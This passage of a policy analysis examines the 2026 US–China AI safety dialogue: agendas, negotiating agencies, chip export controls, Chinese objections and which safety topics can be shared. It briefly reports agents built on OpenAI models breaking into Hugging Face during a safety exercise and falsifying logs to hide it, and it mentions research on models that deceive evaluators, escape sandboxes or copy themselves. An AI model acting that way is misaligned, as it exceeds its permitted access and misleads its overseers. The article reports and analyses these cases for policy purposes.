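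It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue, promised for November, took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants. The presidents' meeting may have replaced it, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but a meeting between presidents is poorly suited to comparing ways to test a model.

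Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use the meeting to put the military understanding in writing or define what counts as an incident, but they will have other urgent business. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump also has less room to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

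### What former negotiators think is possible

Kimmel polled two groups of experts before the September summit. One had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was taking part in unofficial talks on AI safety. Kimmel gave both groups twelve possible topics for an official dialogue and asked them to rate each from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways US–China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

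The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the participants in unofficial talks saw the topics as more urgent. They disagreed much more about feasibility. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had reached an understanding in 2024. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, the freely available code that much of the internet runs on. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic.

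Four topics came out on top when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals
- nuclear risk

Kimmel recommends starting with the first three, because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. But none of the three was among the topics the former officials thought more likely than not to succeed. The poll therefore supports the narrow agenda as the best available option, though people who have negotiated with China think it will probably fail.

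The former officials have seen a lot of failures. In 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on judging each government's intent, which neither trusted the other to do. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the talks on climate change. The suspension of the climate talks is particularly discouraging for supporters of narrow talks, because climate change threatens both countries and has little to do with Taiwan.

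Neither group is neutral. People who take part in unofficial dialogues presumably believe that talking works, and former officials may give too much weight to the talks that went wrong for them. The former officials also all served under American presidents, so their answers are weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would consider feasible.

### Who speaks for each government

Even a government willing to talk has to decide whom to send, which is difficult because the people with expertise often lack authority, and vice versa. The table lists the main agencies that Asia Society describes.

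| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks | Some members of CnAISDA, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Judging security threats | National Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security; the armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
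| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Leading the talks in 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |

Bessent leads for the United States because Trump put him in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. He has a long-standing interest in AI, but the Treasury has never had a major role in AI policy, and his small staff must coordinate the many agencies that want to take part. The Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to become the lead agency on frontier models and helped draft the executive order of June 2026, though its usual work is defending computer networks. The National Security Agency has more influence and plenty of expertise, but it is a spy agency, and Asia Society doubts that it belongs in the opening rounds of talks with China.

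CAISI is an awkward partner for Chinese officials, even though it seems the obvious choice for a discussion of tests. It assesses Chinese models for the American government, and those assessments sometimes become political. It also lost its new head in April 2026, when the White House pushed out Collin Burns after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

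He Lifeng, China's lead negotiator, oversees finance and trade talks with the United States, but another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy. Cai Qi, in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has influence over the internet regulator, which approves generative AI services. The foreign ministry can speak about principles, but it lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI. The armed forces report through a separate chain. So a Chinese delegation could agree to a rule on military AI without any power over the people who would have to follow it. Xi could impose such a rule, which helps explain why so much of the progress in 2026 came at meetings between the two presidents.

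The choice of lead agency also affects what the two sides discuss. Bessent and He have good access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations seem to have lacked. But they also bargain over tariffs and technology, and the Chinese side came to Geneva hoping to discuss export controls. Singer wants the United States to reject any deal that eases those controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and Kimmel wants disputes over them to stay in economic channels. The AI dialogue now runs through an economic channel too, so it will be harder to keep those disputes out of it.

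Asia Society suggests that expert bodies compare tests while diplomatic and security officials supervise them and approve any commitments. China may first need to concentrate its testing in fewer institutions, so that an American agency would know which one to contact. To judge how seriously China takes the technical side, Asia Society will watch whether the Chinese delegation includes Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. Asia Society also says that American officials have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

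### Bringing in the companies

The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Singer argues that American officials should consult these companies closely, partly to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or sensitive security information. A company's engineer would recognise when a harmless-sounding detail about a test reveals how the company trained its model, which a diplomat might miss.

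Kimmel proposes asking for public comments before the talks, as the American government did for a new US–China Board of Trade after the May summit. For AI, it could ask which safety efforts would work less well without the other country's government, what early signs of danger people see in the newest open-weight models, and which industry practices both governments might endorse. Universities and safety organisations could respond too. Asia Society also proposes drawing on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which American developers already share some safety methods.

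Companies have their own interests, as Singer acknowledges. An American developer could gain if the talks led to strict rules for open-weight models, which many of its Chinese competitors release, so its advice about the dangers of such models might be both sincere and self-serving. Including companies also has a diplomatic drawback. Asia Society reports that close cooperation between American companies and their government already reinforces a belief in Beijing that the companies are becoming part of the national security state. Having company staff sit beside American officials would strengthen that belief.

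Written comments would avoid the seating problem, but Chinese officials could read them, so companies would leave out whatever they most wanted to protect. Officials would probably also need private briefings from the companies, followed by talks between the governments alone.

### Disclosure as groundwork for limits on AI

Some people want official talks to go well beyond warnings and shared tests. They want the United States and China to limit how far and how fast they develop AI, with each able to check that the other is complying. Kimmel discusses one such scenario, called Plan A, which borrows from nuclear arms control. In it, the two countries declare how much computing power they have and agree to pause AI training by 2029.

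Disclosure comes first in such a plan because nobody can verify a limit without a baseline. Suppose both countries agreed not to train any model above a certain size. Training a large model takes many chips, so inspectors could look for data centres big enough to do it. But without an initial count of each country's chips, they could not tell whether either country had hidden some. Disclosure also has to be reciprocal, since a government that was the only one to reveal its computing power would show its rival how far ahead or behind it was and learn nothing in return.

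Supporters of limits can point out that tests before release come too late for some dangers. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. A rule about testing models before release would not have prevented this, because the harm came from a safety exercise. A country that stopped developing such systems on its own would still be exposed to its rival's. Only an agreement covering development in both countries would deal with the problem, and neither is likely to sign one it cannot check.

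Former negotiators doubt that China would accept this. Kimmel, who calls such scenarios "wide-eyed", expects Beijing to suspect a covert attempt to contain its rise, and notes that it has been reluctant to offer the openness that arms control depends on. China appears to be racing towards nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel thinks it will treat AI the same way. McGuire argues that America leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a freeze would take away that chance.

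The American government is no keener. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and Bessent has said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. Some politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But even analysts who favour talks tend to reject a sweeping deal. Singer thinks a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

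Chan also thinks that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Kimmel is right that China will not accept limits while it is behind, China may become more willing to discuss limits as it catches up, but an American president may become less willing to discuss anything. Narrow talks largely avoid this difficulty because a warning about a terrorist's use of AI is useful to a country whether it is ahead or behind.

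It is less clear whether narrow talks would grow into broader ones. Since 2024, the two governments have extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military operations more generally, at least by Bessent's account, and have added incidents and testing to their agenda. But they have only agreed to discuss these subjects, and neither has yet publicly accepted a limit on the AI it may build. Asia Society expects the current process to take at least one to two years and to produce a collection of modest measures. Only its most optimistic scenario covers loss of control and AI that improves itself. On that timetable, a pause by 2029 would leave the two governments perhaps a year or two to move from comparing tests to inspecting each other's data centres.

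## Objections in Washington and Beijing

American critics of the AI dialogue worry mostly about what the United States would give up to keep it going, above all advanced chips. Few of them object to the talks themselves. Chinese critics suspect the Americans of using the dialogue to keep China behind.

### Chips, concessions and delay

The most detailed American objection comes from Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models. On this view, Chinese officials come to safety talks to get technology, as their complaints about chip controls in Geneva in 2024 showed.

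McGuire also expects China to treat any limit on AI as arms control, which it distrusts. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after it, they signed agreements on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban, but Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare.

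McGuire would still hold a dialogue about safety only, but he would combine it with "maximum pressure". Before the May 2026 summit, he put the American lead at eight months. He would have the United States tighten its chip controls until that lead grew to 18 or 24 months. He thinks a China that far behind would accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on American AI, and would comply for fear that superior American models would detect cheating.

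This plan asks the United States to accept limits when its lead is largest and it has the least reason to. It may also damage the talks in the meantime. According to Domino Theory, Anthropic, which also wants tighter controls, argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and theft would make technical dialogue harder. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

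Politicians have concentrated on chips too. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI chip. A few days later, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, answered a question about how to approach AI talks with China by saying the United States should sell China no chips. He called each chip "a little Chinese hacker", according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026). In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Nvidia's chief executive kept away from the negotiating table, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

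It is hard to show that the United States allowed these chip sales in exchange for the AI dialogue. The administration decided in December 2025 to allow H200 exports, months before the two presidents agreed to talk. The sales were also small. Nvidia said they made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) suggested that Beijing may have been discouraging purchases, either to help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei or to hold out for something better. But he also described a clearer concession. After China threatened to retaliate, the administration shelved a rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. That concession was part of a trade dispute and had nothing to do with AI safety, but the same officials now handle both issues.

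A few people openly favor trading chips for safety. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip export controls in return for a safety pact, because the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. This suggests that loosening the controls would be a large concession, since China would gain a great deal from access to American chips.

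Most supporters of dialogue also reject trading chips for safety work. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that safety work done half-heartedly, as a concession to another country, would not succeed. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips. His argument is persuasive because a government could easily test a model just for show, and it could not return the benefits it had gained from the chips if the deal collapsed.

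Other critics expect China to stall. Kimmel, who does not share their conclusion, explains that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which Beijing wants in some areas. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, since a dialogue gives them something to put in a summit statement, makes each look responsible and can delay binding rules.

Delay harms the United States only if it puts off other measures while it waits, and so far it does not seem to have done so. According to Feith, the Commerce Department said on 31 May, about two weeks after the two presidents agreed to hold the dialogue, that companies needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in third countries. However, some Chinese supporters of the dialogue want the United States to hold back. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends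 avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. If the two sides met every few months, this could become a near-permanent freeze on such measures, which is what the critics fear. Slow progress alone would not prove that China was stalling, because Asia Society expects the talks to be slowed anyway by both sides' lack of suitable institutions.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, welcomes conversation but opposes formal agreements. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical warnings. Japan signed a 1922 treaty limiting battleships, then withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, after its rivals had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. The think tank expects AI agreements to fare worse,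 because an outsider can count a navy's tonnage but cannot easily tell a compliant AI research programme from a cheating one. The argument is strong against a treaty limiting AI development, but it hardly applies to comparing tests or setting up a crisis line, which are the kinds of exchange R Street supports.

Congress has not divided strictly along party lines over the dialogue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that it would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while James Lankford, a Republican, supported it. In September, 29 House Democrats asked for "sustained and substantive" talks (News, *US House Democrats urge Trump administration for AI diplomacy with China*, 2026). Seventeen senators went further and called for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate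 AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*).

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

Sceptics of China's promises often cite the pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking that Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015. It applied only to theft meant to help a country's companies, not to spying for military or political purposes. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rennack and Theohary, lists three other commitments: to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to work on international norms, and to set up a high-level dialogue. The two sides were to hold the dialogue twice a year and review how well they answered those requests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

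At first the pledge seemed to work. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by 90% in two years. American security executives and government advisers thought Beijing appeared to be keeping its word, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the decline in break-ins to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The company had followed 72 groups since early 2013 and counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them against American targets (The Diplomat, 2016). After the pledge, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

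Several things could explain the earlier decline. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies were exposing Chinese operations in public. The US government indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyber-attacks. About a week before the pledge, news outlets reported that his administration was considering using them against China. These events came too close together to isolate the effect of any one, though some Obama officials thought the decline vindicated their approach, according to MIT Technology Review.

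The counts are also an imperfect measure of compliance. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mainly through its customers and investigations. It counted successful break-ins, but the pledge was about what the hackers stole and why. A company that makes both jet engines and fighter aircraft might attract commercial thieves and military spies, and only the commercial theft would break the pledge. Hackers who became more careful might also steal as much as before while being detected less often.

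Any improvement did not last. In November 2017 the Justice Department indicted three employees of a Chinese security company, Boyusec, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. Security companies soon reported new attacks on American businesses, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. But he also told reporters that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post.

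The record therefore gives little support for relying on a promise from Beijing alone. It fits McGuire's position better, since the decline coincided with indictments and threats of sanctions. But the pledge is an imperfect guide to the AI dialogue. It required China to give up something secret and profitable, and proving a violation meant proving what a government intended. The 2026 understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions has similar weaknesses. A meeting to compare ways of testing models avoids these problems because each side can judge the other's methods without knowing its motives.

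### What the Americans might learn

Critics also expect Chinese participants to learn more than they reveal. Sheehan acknowledges that research on frontier AI safety has deeper roots in the United States. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety results alongside a release in the past year. But the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. China also has years of experience registering models and testing them before release, and Sheehan thinks American regulators could learn from this without copying China's censorship.

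Some former officials reply that talking to a rival is a good way to find out what it is doing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue shows Americans where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. She asked whether the United States really wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

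Sheehan makes a gentler version of the argument. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but a long technical conversation usually shows whether someone has thought hard about a problem. He does not think such a conversation guarantees that China will act. A well-informed Chinese scientist might impress the Americans and still have no influence over what companies release.

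Chu's reply may reassure American hawks, but it would alarm Chinese hawks. If American officials value the talks as a way to find weaknesses to exploit, Chinese officials have good reason to say as little as possible.

### Safety as containment

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs by a writer who has taken part in Track II talks, reports that some Chinese observers see a historical pattern. They say the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming.

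They have evidence for the containment part of this argument. Feith told the Senate that computing power was China's "principal chokepoint", and Mast has said he wants Huawei to struggle. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, American officials complained about China's "misuse of AI" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). The Chinese delegates could reasonably have concluded that the Americans regarded China as the danger.

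Some American safety efforts have also excluded China. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. Its programme to help organisations strengthen their defences grew to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), two commentators who support the dialogue, accept that Mythos could help Chinese institutions defend themselves but think that offering it is politically impossible. For Chinese sceptics, this exclusion is a good reason to doubt American talk of a common threat.

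American proposals to slow AI development often come with measures to preserve America's lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on developers to pace frontier development and on the government to block chip sales to China. On 14 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing would probably weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits.

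US chip controls do not prove that the safety talks are a cover for holding China back. Many of the Americans most eager to do that distrust the talks, and most supporters of the talks want to keep chips off the agenda. China would lose little by comparing ways to check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The suspicion makes more sense for proposals to limit AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that pressing China to restrict its open models would look like a disguised attempt to hold its companies back.

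Disclosure also looks riskier to the country that is behind. Some Chinese experts worry that joint evaluations could help American intelligence study China's AI companies, according to Geopolitechs. They would probably refuse any inspection of a model's internal workings. But they recognise that promises are hard to check from outside. Their caution therefore makes it harder to agree on meaningful limits.

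Another Chinese objection is that American promises may not outlast the president who makes them. A later Congress could undermine an agreement, or use China's disclosures as evidence that China had broken one. Congress is already moving to require location tracking on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for such a bill in March, and senators have added a similar measure to the annual defence bill. The Chinese objection resembles R Street's fear that China would sign an agreement and then ignore it. Both are reasons to prefer exchanges that help each side immediately, such as a warning about a software flaw, over promises that need years of good faith.

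Sun and Zhang (2024), two Tsinghua researchers writing in *AI* after the Geneva talks, made the mildest version of the Chinese complaint. They called it contradictory for the United States to offer dialogue while suppressing China's technology sector, and doubted that doing both could build trust. They still wanted the talks to continue because the two countries have complementary experience, the United States in basic research and large models and China in applying AI.

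### Beijing's preferred terms

China would rather discuss AI's dangers in forums that the United States does not dominate. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations in which every country has a fair chance to develop and use AI. It also criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation. One of the project's two leaders works at Cambridge, and its contributors include people from Brazil, Sri Lanka and Russia, but everyone in the writing group came from institutions in China.

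China has also launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains. They may therefore treat it as a rival bloc, even if its members do useful work on safety.

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, has described more precisely what China might accept from the Americans. According to Concordia AI, she wants exchanges to be reciprocal and says China will not be "folded passively" into reviews and compliance rules that the United States has defined alone. She would limit the agenda to serious risks, so that "AI security" does not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of scientists. She also wants developing countries to have a say.

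These terms suit China's interests. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese companies use this openness to spread their technology at home and abroad. Wider access for developing countries would therefore mean more users for Chinese models. Wider access has merits of its own, since countries without frontier developers would still suffer from an AI-enabled attack. But China's interest in it helps explain why Beijing sees openness as part of good governance while many Americans see it as proliferation.

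Chinese experts disagree about which forum to use. Some fear that a two-country arrangement, or "G2", would damage China's standing as a voice for developing countries. Yet the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued in May that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world towards effective governance. The two positions could be compatible if the countries used different forums for different matters. A UN body could agree on common definitions or help poorer countries test models, but it would be a bad place to reveal an unpatched flaw in banking software, because the warning would reach every member state before the banks had fixed it.

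### The Chinese case for talking anyway

Several prominent Chinese figures want dialogue despite these objections. In early 2026 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in Davos for the official talks to resume. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should check their brakes before setting off. Xie was speaking as an official, so his support is better evidence of Beijing's position than the others' is.

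Xiao, of Tsinghua University, gives the fullest argument for communication. She does not expect the two governments to trust each other, and she thinks their distrust makes communication more important. If an American AI agent malfunctioned and disrupted a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. The more hostile they thought Washington was, the more likely they would be to retaliate.

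She also cites the episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain them. This single case counts against the idea that only American technology is useful for safety, but the defenders did not need an agreement between governments to use the model.

Xiao criticises her own government too. Beijing often calls for serious technical engagement, yet in September it still had not published an agenda or specific goals for the dialogue, so the Americans were shaping most of the proposed topics. Beijing's failure to publish its goals weakens the complaint that Washington sets the terms, though officials who announce their goals in advance give away some of their bargaining position.

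### What each side means by "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety, as in preventing accidents, or security, as in protection from enemies. A negotiator who hears it in a discussion of AI may not know which the speaker means. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July, for example, he could have meant models that obey their users or technology that foreign powers cannot cut off. Kimmel warns that the two governments might sign a statement about safety that each understands differently.

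The differences were larger a few years ago. China's early AI rules dealt mainly with what systems might say. After the two presidents agreed in 2023 to hold talks, Wang's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* predicted that the most fruitful subjects would be AI's social effects and its use against crime and terrorism. In 2026, Geopolitechs still described Chinese participants in unofficial talks as preoccupied with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss models that deceive people or escape control.

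China's official guidance has since moved closer to the American concerns. A national standards committee, TC260, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Zhao, version 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September, China's internet regulator separately called for vigilance about models that bypass the barriers of a sandbox, an enclosed environment for testing software.

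American usage of "AI safety" has moved towards national security. The testing body CAISI dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, and Xiao says the Trump administration's two AI directives of June 2026 mainly concern cyber-attacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and deliberate misuse. On paper, the Chinese framework now describes loss of control at least as directly as these directives do, so American officials who assume that "AI safety" in Beijing means only censorship are out of date.

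Framework 3.0 is guidance, however, and does not give independent evaluators a legal right to watch a model during training. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. They let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but Zhao notes that merely releasing a model's weights for download may not count as providing a service. American law does not require evaluators inside the laboratories either. Amodei has proposed this, but it is not government policy.

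A glossary can clear up some of the remaining confusion. If the two delegations agreed on what counts as a model escaping a sandbox, they could compare how often it happens and which tests detect it. They would have more trouble with disinformation. Xiao lists a coordinated response to AI-generated disinformation as a possible area of cooperation, but the two governments disagree about what people should be free to say, and Kimmel expects them never to agree on censorship.

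The two governments sometimes clash because they mean the same thing by "security." The United States has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cyber-security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model. Each government was trying to protect its networks from the other's technology. Open-weight models raise a similar conflict. Both delegations would understand a proposal to restrict them, but the Chinese delegation would probably reject it because China's leading companies depend on releasing such models.

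## Which subjects can be discussed without helping a rival

Even delegations that agree on what "safety" means need subjects they can discuss without giving away anything important. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists such subjects for unofficial US–Chinese meetings. Guest and Williams both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, and Guest had co-written the handbook for organisers of such meetings a few months earlier.

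### How a conversation can help a rival

One of the two harms Guest and Williams worry about is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. Dual-use abilities serve both civilian and military purposes, or both good and bad ones. Coding skill is an example, because it also helps with cyber-attacks.

A conversation about safety can spread this knowledge when a technique has a capability externality, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. Training on people's preferences makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at doing what its developer wants, and a developer who works for an army may want help with weapons. Anyone who explained the technique to a rival before it became widely known would have given them both benefits, because the same training produces both. Explaining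 it now would tell a rival almost nothing new, since every serious developer knows it. The same problem arises with any safety technique that is new today.

The side effects can also be hard to foresee. Guest and Williams note that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts.

The other harm is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how capable a country's AI is against its government's wishes. This can hurt the country even if the rival learns nothing about how to build a better model. A participant might disclose the information on purpose, hoping to build trust, or by accident while describing what a company is investing in. A rival that learned of a weakness in the AI running a power grid would know where to attack. If it learned that a country had excellent AI cyber-defences,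 it might look for non-digital ways to compete. Greater certainty about the other side's strength might also make it bolder. Theorists disagree about whether disclosure also speeds up a race.

Guest and Williams leave out spying on the people who attend. They also do not weigh the two harms against the benefits of talking, so a topic's place on their list shows that it is fairly safe, not that it is worth a meeting.

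### The safer topics

They apply much the same test to each subject, which is whether people can discuss it usefully without private technical details or private information about what anyone's AI can do. Governance passes most easily. Participants can compare how companies assess risks before a release, or discuss whether it works to tie safety measures to a model's abilities, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does. They can debate whether a country needs one AI regulator or several, which risks need international rules, and where to draw red lines. A lawyer can explain how an outside audit works without knowing the model's design.

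Keeping dangerous AI away from third countries and armed groups is also a fairly safe subject, as long as participants stick to measures that still work when everybody understands them. For example, they could discuss what researchers should not publish, because knowing the custom does not help anyone get around it. But details of how a company guards its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, would help a thief. In May 2026 Bessent said the two governments would set up a "protocol" to keep dangerous models from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

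If they rely on published research, experts can discuss how AI might cause a catastrophe. Guest and Williams give the example of an experiment showing that deceptive language models stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Chinese and American scientists could work out together what this means for developers. They would probably learn more if somebody described a similar problem in an unreleased model, but that would also reveal something about the model. Nearly every topic on the list involves this trade-off.

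Among technical safety methods, Guest and Williams favour three that they think add little to a model's usefulness. The first, multi-agent safety, aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact. Even fairly simple trading algorithms did real damage together in the "flash crash" of 2010. Cooperation is especially valuable here because an accident might involve an American system and a Chinese one. The research seemed unlikely to spread dangerous abilities because it improved how systems interact without changing the systems themselves. That judgement may no longer hold, because companies now run hundreds of agents together and a better way to coordinate them may also be a better product.

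The case for the other two methods has held up better. Power aversion means building models that do not seek money or influence beyond what a task needs, which would tend to make them less capable. Anomaly detection spots unusual behaviour, and its false alarms may slow a system down. Sharing either method could still reveal something about a particular system if the method depended on how that system works. By contrast, Guest and Williams expect better techniques for human feedback to spread capabilities along with safety.

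A misuse filter that an American designed to block requests for malware might help a Chinese company block political speech, since Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

Guest and Williams separate evaluations of a model's offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evaluations of its evasive abilities, such as copying itself to a server its developer does not control. Testers often use prompts or extra training to draw out an ability, so explaining a good test for an offensive ability can amount to explaining how to get it. Guest and Williams consider tests for evasion safer to share, because a rival would find it much harder to turn a model that escapes everyone's control into a weapon.

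The distinction is useful but imperfect. METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, has studied whether AI agents can replicate themselves without help. Guest and Williams point out that such work could help anyone who wants to build a more capable agent. Some testing advice applies only to models above a certain level of ability, so offering it implies that one has such a model.

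People can reveal a secret without stating it. If a participant mentions that a company has started red-teaming its models for biological weapons, listeners may conclude that the models have become good at biology. They may draw a similar conclusion from a sudden increase in safety measures, or from a delegation that keeps returning to cyber-attacks, and they may be wrong. Guest and Williams therefore count the question of which risks regulators should deal with first among the riskier topics, even though it sounds harmless. They also include a government's intentions for AI. This is awkward because these are two of the things each side most wants to know. Organisers could reduce the problem by drawing the agenda from published research before anyone arrives, so that nobody's choice of subject gives much away.

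### Four risks of working together

Joint research requires more than conversation. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that a government might see in it:

- it could advance the most capable AI in the world as a side effect
- it could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead
- it could expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid
- it could give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software

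They then judge how serious each risk is in four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
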